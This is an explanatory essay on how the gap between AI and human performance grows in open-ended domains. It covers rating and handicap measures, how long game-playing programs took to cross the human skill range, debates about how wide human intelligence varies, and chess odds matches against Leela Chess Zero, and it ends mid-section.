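# How the gap between AI and human ability grows in open-ended domains

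## What it means for an AI's lead over people to grow

Computer programs overtook the best human chess players in the late 1990s and the best Go players around 2016, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also produce new results in mathematics and the sciences. After a system overtakes the best human, it usually keeps improving, and its lead may stay small or become enormous. That lead is the capability gap, the difference in performance between an AI system and people on the same task, under a stated measure.

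People who study how the gap will change give three answers. One is that it becomes overwhelming, because better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. Another is that it grows slowly and steadily, because each improvement is harder to make than the one before. A third is that it soon stops growing, because AI reaches the best performance possible for any player or problem-solver, and that this limit is not far above the best people.

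In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that whether AI capability grows steadily or explosively depends on how it scales with effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms). They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step in capability takes exponentially more effective compute, capability rises in a straight line. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. They leave open which of these holds, but they think a plateau at or near the human level is unlikely, because an AI's speed, memory and capacity for exact copying all grow with computing power, while a person's do not.

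Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. According to a summary in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that performance has a ceiling in tasks such as geopolitical forecasting and persuasion, because chance decides much of the outcome and leaves little room for anyone to outperform. A reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology* uses the history of chess to suggest how that argument may hold up over time. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result for every game, and much of science and strategy has neither, so whether there is a ceiling may well depend on the task.

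### Growth over what kind of time

A lead can grow "over time" in three senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In the usual sense, AI's lead over people grows as new systems outperform older ones. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compiled ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. Such a trend has many causes, including faster machines, bigger budgets and better ideas from programmers.

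A single system can also extend its lead over people during one training run, without a redesign. The relevant evidence is its learning curve. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two cases. The Go program AlphaGo kept finding new ways to play as it trained, including ways that would beat a person who had studied its earlier ones. AdA, a program that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the program's neural network.

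The lead can also grow within one contest or project, where the AI system stays the same and both sides get more time, such as an hour instead of a minute or a month instead of an afternoon. The lead grows if the AI uses the extra time better than people do, and only timed comparisons can show whether it does. An AI system could be far ahead after an hour but behind after a week, even if each new version improved on the last.

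How much a chess program's rating improves depends on the time allowed per game. Computer Chess Index (2026) lists ratings for each version of Stockfish, the strongest chess program. Between version 13, from February 2021, and version 18, from January 2026, Stockfish gained 190 points in games with a short time limit and 93 in games with a long one. A likely reason is that programs make fewer mistakes when they have more time to think, so the better program has fewer to exploit.

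### Open-ended and bounded domains

Noughts and crosses is a bounded domain. A child can learn never to lose, and two perfect players always draw, so even the most powerful computer has no lead over someone who has learned to play perfectly.

A domain is open-ended if performance can still get much better than today's best. Scientific research is the clearest example, because nobody knows of a point at which discoveries run out.

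Chess lies between the two. The game is finite, so perfect play exists, but computers have worked it out only for positions with seven pieces or fewer. When programs first passed the human champions, they still had a great deal of room to improve, but that room may now be shrinking. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg, 2020) examines nearly 100,000 games between programs rated above any human. Equally rated programs drew 46% of their games at the lower end of that range and as many as 84% at the top. Among strong human players of equal rating, the share ran from 35% to 55%. If perfect play leads to a draw, which nobody has proved, draws should become more common as players approach it. A domain can therefore be open-ended for people even when machines have little room left to improve.

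"Open-ended" also has a technical sense in AI research, where Hughes and colleagues apply it to systems rather than domains. They call a system open-ended, to a given observer, if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. Novel means that, whatever the observer knows at a given moment, some later product will be harder for them to predict than the earlier ones. Learnable means that seeing more of the past products makes the next one easier to predict. A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once the viewer has grasped that it is static, there is nothing more to learn. A system working in an open-ended domain may not be open-ended itself, because it can stop producing novel things while the domain still has plenty of room for them. From here on, "open-ended" refers to domains.

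### Three ways to measure the gap

The first measure is a difference in ratings. After each event a chess federation compares a player's actual score with the score their rating predicted, and moves the rating up or down by a fraction of the discrepancy. The prediction depends only on D, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The odds are the higher-rated side's expected score divided by the lower-rated side's, which simplifies to 10^(D/400), where D is the lead in rating points. A lead of 120 points makes the odds about 2 to 1, and every further 120 points roughly doubles them. A lead of 400 points makes them 10 to 1.

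Chessdom's *New record* reported a rating of 3707 for Stockfish. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by former world champion Magnus Carlsen. With Stockfish's rating rounded to 3700, its lead is 818 points, which gives odds of about 110 to 1. At those odds, Carlsen would score one point, from one win or two draws, for about every 110 points Stockfish scored.

That figure is a rough estimate. Berg tested the formula on about 2.1 million games between people and found that weaker players do better against much stronger ones than it predicts. For a player rated 2400 with the white pieces against Carlsen, then rated 2872, the formula gives an expected score of about 6%. Berg's correction raises this to about 15%, partly by accounting for the advantage of moving first. In games between programs, the weaker side does worse than the formula predicts. Nobody knows which correction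 applies to games between a person and a program.

A deeper difficulty is that ratings compare players within one pool, and today's programs play each other and hardly ever play rated people. Stockfish 18 is rated 4103 on a list that CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, keeps for a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Subtracting Carlsen's 2882 from that would give odds of more than 1,100 to 1, ten times the earlier figure, but the calculation would mean nothing because rating differences are sound only within a list.

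A handicap avoids this problem because it needs only games between the two sides. The stronger side gives up something at the start, and its lead is measured by how much it must give up to make the contest even. The *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, an online tool, defines one chess player as "one pawn stronger" than another if they can start a pawn down and still score evenly. Handicaps remain informative when ordinary results no longer are. If a program wins a hundred games out of a hundred, another hundred wins add little information, but a match it plays without its queen may add a lot. However, the unit is specific to the game, and a pawn has no equivalent in biology.

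For work with no opponent, the natural measure is the time or resources people would need to match the AI. Genewein and colleagues use this measure to define artificial superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts' work amounts to at least 100,000 years of skilled labour. The definition limits them to the technology of 2010 because better tools would keep raising the human baseline. Given enough time and modern computers, the experts could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. Unlike pawns and ratings, this measure can be applied to science. But nobody will run the ten-year comparison, so for very large leads the number has to be an estimate.

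### The choice of scale

Suppose a program adds 400 points to its lead over the human champion every decade. The same history looks like this on three scales, starting from level:

| Decades | Rating lead | Odds | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

In one set of games, an AI's lead over people grows steadily when measured by rating, grows faster and faster when measured by odds, and reaches a ceiling within two decades when measured by expected score. A claim that the lead is "exploding" or "levelling off" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scale.

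Thompson and colleagues found an average gain of 37.6 rating points a year, which is a straight line on the Elo scale. Measured as odds against a fixed opponent, the same gain is growth of 24% a year. At that rate the odds double every 3.2 years and grow more than 600,000-fold over the 62 years of data. The researchers also found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more points in chess and 246 in Go, which they present as exponential effort for linear reward. The chess result looks much less like diminishing returns when measured in odds, because each doubling of computing power multiplied a program's odds by about one and a half.

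Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that describing progress as exponential requires a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and that nobody has such a scale for AI capability. Games come closest, because being good at a game is almost the same as winning it, but Lewis is hesitant even about games. The best chess programs practically never lose to a person, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. At a high level, players lose only when they make a clear mistake, which people sometimes do and the programs don't.

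Measuring ability in time still leaves open how large an advance is. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case ability would rise with the logarithm of the time horizon. But the best unit depends on the purpose. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so hours are a sensible unit for estimating what work an AI system could replace. Ability could also be measured against the range from beginner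 to best human, though researchers dispute how narrow that range is.

Benchmark percentages are the measure least suited to showing a large lead, because a benchmark has a fixed set of questions and its score can't exceed 100%. If the best expert gets 90%, no AI system can lead by more than 10 points, even if it could answer much harder questions. Two systems that both score 100% may differ in ability as much as a schoolteacher and a Fields medallist who both get full marks on an arithmetic test.

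Percentages below 100 are also hard to interpret. In *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, Vaintrob uses the example of FrontierMath, a collection of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, which could reflect either a broad advance in mathematical ability or one new skill that solves 60 similar problems. Vaintrob would use such scores to rank models loosely, but would not draw conclusions from the shape of the curve. Vaintrob has fewer concerns about time horizons, which estimate a real-world quantity directly, and about Elo ratings, which are crisp because their units come from the game itself but reflect what people care about less directly. Neither measure has a built-in maximum, so both can show a lead that keeps growing.

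## How long machines took to pass from beginner to champion and beyond

Games give the longest record of machines catching up with people and then surpassing them. In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reviewed that record. For each game, it looked for the year a program first played as well as a human beginner and the year one first matched or surpassed the best humans, then followed later progress.

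### Chess

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) defines a beginner as a player with an Elo rating of about 800, and a superhuman program as one rated higher than any person has ever been. The first complete chess program, Bernstein's of about 1957, may have been roughly as strong as a beginner, but that estimate comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The end date is more certain. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above the highest rating any person had reached, Garry Kasparov's 2851. Chess programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman.

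The better-known date is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. AI Impacts did not use it because winning one short match doesn't prove that the winner is the stronger player. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, the group's lead researcher, Grace (2015), had earlier ended the count at Kasparov's defeat and got about four decades.

By July 2020 the best program on the Swedish list was rated 3558, which was 656 points higher than Rybka. Programs improved at about the same pace after passing the human champion as before, gaining an average of 47 points a year over those 14 years compared with 43 a year on the way from beginner to champion. The human range, from 800 to Magnus Carlsen's 2882, spans 2,082 points, and the best program in 2020 was about a third of that distance above the top.

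Progress was less even from year to year. The top rating jumped by 303 points in 2008, when the association also moved to faster computers, and then stood still for four years.

The Swedish list closed at the end of 2023, but other testers have carried on. Pohl (2026), who tests each new version of Stockfish, rated version 19 at 3905 in December 2026 and version 16, from June 2023, at 3811. Version 16 took 36.9% of the points in 3,000 games against version 19. The rating has risen by about 30 points a year, and the gains have not slowed, since versions 18 and 19 added 29 and 30 points. The developers measured larger gains in their own tests, up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 for Stockfish 19.

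Pohl's method makes such gains easier to see. Its games start from openings that were chosen to prevent draws and that give White an advantage. White won 36.5% of the 39,000 games with version 19, and Black won only 41 games. Ordinary starting positions would probably produce many more draws and make the versions look closer in strength.

### Other games

Machines took about 38 years to go from beginner to champion at draughts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts the count around 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed his program on television, and ends it in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title. The six draws suggest that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but they don't show that it was better.

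By the strictest measure, draughts programs could improve for only another 13 years after they caught up with the human champion. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that either side can force a draw from the starting position, and worked out how. A program can still get better at beating people who make mistakes, but no program will ever beat a perfect player. Chess programs, by contrast, have now been improving for 20 years since Rybka.

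Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that machines took about 21 years to cross the range of human skill in StarCraft, a war game in which players command armies in real time. Both the start and end dates are debatable. The count starts with the game's release in 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs thought that even a simple one could have beaten a newcomer then. It ends in December 2018, when AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 at the sequel, StarCraft II. Komincz appears to have finished 13th on that year's professional circuit, so AlphaStar had reached a high professional level but had not necessarily passed the best players. Scientific American reported that critics also argued the matches were unfair. Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less well with people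 if it isn't allowed to give commands faster than a human can.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that poker programs took 18 years to go from better than average (Loki, 1997) to practically unbeatable (Cepheus, 2015) at limit Texas hold 'em. Grace estimates that backgammon programs took about two decades.

Progress was much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Grace had noted in 2015 that the clearest cases of machines passing quickly through the range of human ability were in easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic and simple perception.

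| Domain | Starting level | Top human level | Years between | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Continuing in 2026 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Perfect play known since 2007 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | At least 3 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | About 21 | At least 2 years |
| Limit hold 'em | 1997 (above average) | 2015 | 18 | Close to perfect play in 2015 |

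### Go over two years and over thirty

People cite Go more often than any other game as a sudden victory for AI. The first Go program dates from 1968. Early programs seldom played in tournaments, so their strength is uncertain. But *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) concludes from informed guesses by Go experts that programs were better than human beginners by 1987.

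They were still weak ten years later. According to Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the best program of 1997, Handtalk, won a prize of 250,000 Taiwan dollars for beating an 11-year-old child. It had a handicap of 11 stones, which means that it began the game with 11 pieces already on the board. No program had beaten a professional on even terms by September 2015. DeepMind's AlphaGo then played these matches:

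| Date | Opponent | AlphaGo's result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, the European champion | Won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles | Won 4–1 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Leading professionals, in fast online games | Won 60–0 |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | Won 3–0 |

AlphaGo played the online games under the name Master. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke.

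Grace uses that last result to date when AI surpassed the best human Go players. Three games are too few to prove that AlphaGo was better than Ke in May. But the October version beat the May version 89 games to 11, which is odds of about 8 to 1. Odds multiply under the Elo formula, so if the May version would have won more than 11% of a long series against Ke, the October version would have won more than half. The May version's 3–0 win makes that condition easy to accept, so 2017 is a reasonable date for superhuman Go.

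Grace's longer record shows that Go programs had been climbing the human ranks for decades, though Alexander had presented their progress as a sudden leap in an earlier essay. In that essay, programs went from losing to children to beating the world's best in 20 years, and from never having beaten a professional to overwhelming champion in six months. The human ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then through the amateur dan grades, and up to 9 dan for the best professionals. In January 2015, nine months before the match with Fan, Grace described the programs as not yet superhuman but getting close.

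The two impressions differ partly because they use different measures. A program that climbs from beginner to strong amateur improves a great deal, but its record against champions stays at zero. Its results then change quickly as it reaches their level. Under the Elo formula, a program rated 400 points below the champion has an expected score of 9%, and one rated 400 points above has an expected score of 91%.

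Even so, Go programs improved quickly at the end of their long, slow climb. At the average pace Thompson and colleagues found for chess programs, a gain of 800 points takes about 21 years. In less than a year and a half, Go programs went from no even-terms wins over professionals to 60 in a row. Alexander, who had come to find Grace's data convincing, still counted AlphaGo as a big leap.

### How wide is the human range?

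The disagreement about Go is part of a larger one about AI. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. They imagine a "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends, with a mouse and a chimpanzee not far below the idiot. On a scale of all possible minds, he argued, the idiot and Einstein sit at almost the same point, because their brains have nearly the same design.

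Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's view with invented dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, people might expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky was right, it could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. AI would spend hardly any time at about human level, and its lead would be large almost as soon as it had one.

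In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that programs had been roughly as good as the best players for about a week in late January. Because DeepMind had fixed the date of the match against Lee in advance and was unlikely to hit such a short period by luck, he expected a lopsided score. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game after some strange moves. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss partly undermined his analysis, and that the stage at which a program is partly superhuman but still has flaws people can exploit might last longer than he had thought.

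Grace (2015) had already disputed an earlier step of the argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. She accepts that human brains are nearly identical, but denies that this makes it easy to build a machine that crosses the human range. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars with the same design. Some go at hundreds of miles an hour, and others barely move because a part is broken. Repairing a broken one might take an afternoon, because nearly all the design work is already done. Someone whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour may still need two centuries of engineering to match the fast ones.

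People may differ in intelligence for the same sort of reason. Every generation has new genetic mutations, most of those that have any effect are harmful, and natural selection removes them only gradually. Ability would then vary widely whether intelligence was easy or hard to improve by design. Grace concludes that we can learn very little from the similarity of human brains about how fast AI will pass from one level to another.

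AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses differences in performance as direct evidence that human ability varies widely. It cites a 1957 finding that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The time programs took to go from beginner to champion in games also suggests a wide range, since a narrow one would not have taken decades to cross.

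A reader of Grace's 2015 post raised a good objection to using games this way. A chess champion differs from a beginner in training as well as intelligence, and perhaps mostly in training. The decades programs took to get from beginner to champion may therefore reflect how much there is to learn about chess, and be only weak evidence of the distance between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one.

Grace also gave a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs of the time gained 30 to 60 rating points each time computing power doubled. She roughly estimated the equivalent gain for people from brain size, which has a standard deviation of about 10%. Doubling it would be a change of about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about a third with intelligence, so the doubling would go with an increase of roughly two standard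 deviations in intelligence, which might add 300 points to a chess rating. AI that worked more like a brain could then gain far more from each doubling than chess programs had. Grace calls each correlation in this chain problematic, and the last step relies on an estimate that its author did not justify.

### Explanations for the slow crossing

Alexander found both sides persuasive and tried to reconcile them. He thought harmful mutations could explain why people vary, but not his main puzzle, which was why AI should take so long to cross the gap between an average person and Einstein. That gap still seemed to him immeasurably smaller than the one between a mouse and an average person.

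Another possibility was that brains are not built for tasks like chess. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer on which a child may only play Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Poor chess players may be using their brains in this roundabout way, while masters have found a way to use more of the brain's power. The worst human play would then be about as bad as chess can be, so programs would have to cover almost the whole scale from bad to excellent within the human range. Driving seems to count against this explanation, because people's brains are well suited to seeing objects and moving among them, yet when Alexander wrote, self-driving cars had also been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

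Driving suggested a third explanation, that machines' abilities are uneven. A self-driving car had faster reactions than any person and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or with animals on the road. A mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills might average out to something within the human range, though Alexander was surprised that this should happen so often. One of his readers answered that people only arrange contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, so nobody holds one in compiling spreadsheets, which a computer would win at once.

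Alexander thought the best explanation for the data was that the human range really is enormous. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI that improved by the same number of points each year would then spend most of its history between the idiot and Einstein. He had little direct evidence for such a scale. The best he could find was a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. Whether people are further from chimpanzees than chimpanzees are from mice depends on the choice of scale, as with ratings and odds in chess. The gap between people and chimpanzees is the larger one by subtraction (5 against 2) but the smaller one by division (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5).

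If Alexander is right that the human range is wide, AI would take a long time to cross it in science or politics, as it did in chess. More worrying to him, evolution went from chimpanzees to people in a short time, which suggests that once a mind of the right kind exists, it is easy to scale up. AI could then cross the human range slowly and still go far beyond it.

### The reassessment of 2025

Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were the first test of the dispute outside narrow tasks. For years they seemed neither stupid nor brilliant. When a critic wrote in 2025 that the chart with the village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between them, partly out of youthful idealism. He added that AI had still crossed it in about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history. Models had arguably reached the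 idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had conceded a claim he never made. They understood the original post to be about how far intelligence could extend above the human level. On their reading, the differences between people are the ones we know best, but we can't infer from them how much more intelligent a mind could be. Slow progress through the human range doesn't contradict that point. Yudkowsky replied that he had conceded only the point about how long it takes to get from one level to the other.

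The same debate produced an explanation specific to language models. They first learn by imitating human text, far more of which comes from ordinary people than from geniuses. Imitation could therefore bring a model to roughly human level quickly, after which further gains would be harder. On this view, the slow crossing results from the training method, and a different kind of AI might still pass through the human range very quickly. One objection is that the length of tasks models can complete has grown smoothly, with no slowdown at the point where imitation should have stopped helping.

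*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* roughly estimates how long general models take to cross the range of human ability. It places people and AI models on one scale, using their scores on technical and scientific benchmarks. On this scale, models passed the average person in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. The paper forecast that models would match top performers in October 2027, with a 95% range from May 2027 to March 2028, although recent gains in mathematics have come faster than forecast. The human data are sparse, and benchmark scores don't directly measure the ability to do research.

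If the estimate is roughly right, the crossing takes about five years, which is far longer than the day in Alexander's illustration but much shorter than the decades programs needed in chess, Go and draughts. Grace wrote in 2015 that it wasn't clear why a more general method should progress faster than narrow programs, but so far, on technical benchmarks, it seems to have done so.

### The limits of rating histories

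The chess record is the most precise of these histories, but it is only weakly tied to human play. The Swedish association used games against humans to calibrate its list in 2000, and a human champion last played a major match against a program in 2006. Pohl calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human-scale rating exists for these programs.

Different lists also give the same program very different ratings, and none of these ratings measures its lead over people. In *CEGT*, Schüle (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3612, while Pohl rates it at 3875. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) rates the same version at 3829 and 4093 in two variants of chess.

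The best human players also improve over time. AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's peak is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. When people improve by studying the machines, the measured gap understates how much the machines have improved.

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* (2022) lists only five domains in its index, namely chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of an eye disease from images. The group's ImageNet study adds a sixth. Most of these are games with fixed rules and a clear winner, and none is a science or a form of real-world strategy. AI Impacts warns that slow crossings may be less common in other domains.

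Years are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because they depend on how hard people were trying. Programmers have worked on chess since the 1950s, while much of the final progress in Go came from one company with a new method and a lot of computing power. People designed all these programs and decided when to replace them. AI Impacts notes that past crossing times would be a poorer guide if AI began to make large improvements to itself. The width of the human range would still matter, but AI could cross it at a very different speed.

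## Handicap matches: how large a head start people need in chess

A handicap can make a lopsided contest close, and changes in strength are much easier to detect in a close contest. By the Elo formula, a program 818 points above the human champion has an expected score of 99.1%, and another 100 points would raise it only to 99.5%. Detecting that difference would take thousands of games. Between evenly matched players, the same 100 points would raise the stronger side's expected score from 50% to 64%, a difference that might show up in a few dozen games.

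A handicap also gives people a reason to play. Without one, games between people and programs have for more than 20 years been too one-sided to interest players or spectators, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024).

### What the pieces are worth

In chess, each side starts with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns, and wins by trapping the other side's king. In the usual handicap, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Starting without a knight is called giving "knight odds".

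Chess players learn a rough value for each piece, measured in pawns. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* argues that these values apply late in a game, and estimates different ones for pieces missing from the start:

| Piece | Usual value | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 4 |
| Queen | 9 | 8 |

A rook is worth less at the start because it begins shut in a corner and usually joins the fight late.

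How many rating points an extra piece is worth depends on how well the player can use it. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* quotes an estimate by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped to develop the chess program Komodo. Kaufman thought an extra knight made up for a rating deficit of about 1,000 points if the weaker player was an international master (rated about 2400), but only about 600 points if the weaker player was rated 1800. For an average eight-year-old, it might be worth 50 points, because a child soon loses a piece by mistake. Handicap results are therefore easiest to compare when the human opponents are about equally strong.

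### From knight odds to rook odds

Kaufman recalls that in the mid-2010s, Komodo could start without a knight and play about evenly with ordinary grandmasters in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. In long games with the same handicap, it could barely compete with players rated 2100.

In April 2020 the chess program Komodo gave knight odds to David Smerdon, a semi-retired Australian grandmaster, meaning that it started each game without one of its knights. Doggers's *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* describes this as the first formal match on record in which a grandmaster received knight odds from any opponent in rapid chess, a format slower than blitz. About three quarters of the predictions favoured the program. Smerdon lost the first game after a blunder in the opening and won the other five. Marcogio9 reports that a later version, Komodo Dragon, did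 somewhat better, scoring 7 points out of 21 in three matches against grandmasters.

Most later results come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Since 2024, volunteers have built versions of Leela specially for handicap games, and anyone can play against them on the website Lichess. The table shows the main matches. "15 min + 10 s" means each player started with 15 minutes and gained 10 seconds with every move.

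| Date | Human side | Handicap | Clock | Program's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | David Smerdon (against Komodo) | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
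| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 of 8 (44%) |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5 of 9 (94%) |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14 of 34 (41%) |

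The matches with Navara and Liang give the cleanest comparison over time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that the two grandmasters had almost identical ratings, and they played at the same handicap and mostly at the same speed. Leela's score rose from 30% to 68% in nine months, a gain of nearly 280 points by the Elo formula. Stockfish has recently gained about 30 points a year on Pohl's list. The two matches had only 24 games in total, so Leela's true gain could easily be 100 points more or less, but later results also suggest that it was large.

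Caruana was second in the world rankings when he lost 8.5–0.5. Nakamura won his first game at knight odds but none after that. His result was still good by comparison. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, without a win. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that the bigger head start of rook odds then helped Nakamura less than he had expected.

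People can give odds too, which allows a direct comparison between the best human and the program when both start from behind. Nakamura reached a rating of about 2300 on Chess.com in a long series of blitz games in which he deliberately gave up his queen for a knight or bishop, or slightly more. Kaufman (2024), in *LeelaPieceOdds*, estimated that Leela would reach about 3200 with a slightly larger handicap. The 900-point difference is rough, because Kaufman converted Leela's results from a different website and time limit.

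### Rook odds in Jerusalem and a queen for a knight online

Most of these matches were fast, and people make many more mistakes when they have to hurry. An event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 tested Leela in long games. The organisers offered prize money for wins and draws and took steps to rule out cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card, while each human player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

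Of the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so its results correspond to a rating of 2321, just above the 2300 needed for the title of FIDE Master, two ranks below grandmaster. Against opponents rated 2150 or more, it had 9 wins, 5 draws and 3 losses, which corresponds to a higher rating of 2417. According to the developers, this is because Leela is set up for an opponent good enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on.

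Lichess also rates the accuracy of each player's moves by checking them against Stockfish. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90–92%. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until a serious mistake by its opponent made the game close, then won through the opponent's further small errors. Most of the losses did not involve giving away a rook in one move.

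The 2321 figure may be too low. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings, which take time to catch up. Leela also won both its games at knight odds, one of them against the highest-rated player there. From all this, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the break-even rating, at which a person would score half the points in long games, is about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. A strong grandmaster is rated about 2600, and the knight-odds estimate rests mainly on earlier games.

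In blitz, the human player needs to be much stronger. Between a major upgrade in February 2025 and that December, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 of its games at rook odds (starting without a rook) against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50. The grandmasters' average rating was 2714, and Leela's performance rating was 2909.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. By the values above, that is a head start of about five pawns, more than a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, with a limit of three minutes each. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and several days later Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, won the prize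 with a total score of 20–14. The next best score was 25–32. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and said practice against Leela at full queen odds had helped.

### Playing for human mistakes

An ordinary chess program chooses its moves by assuming that its opponent will find the best reply. This works well from an even position. In a losing position, every move loses to the best reply, so the assumption does little to help the program pick the move that a person would find hardest to answer.

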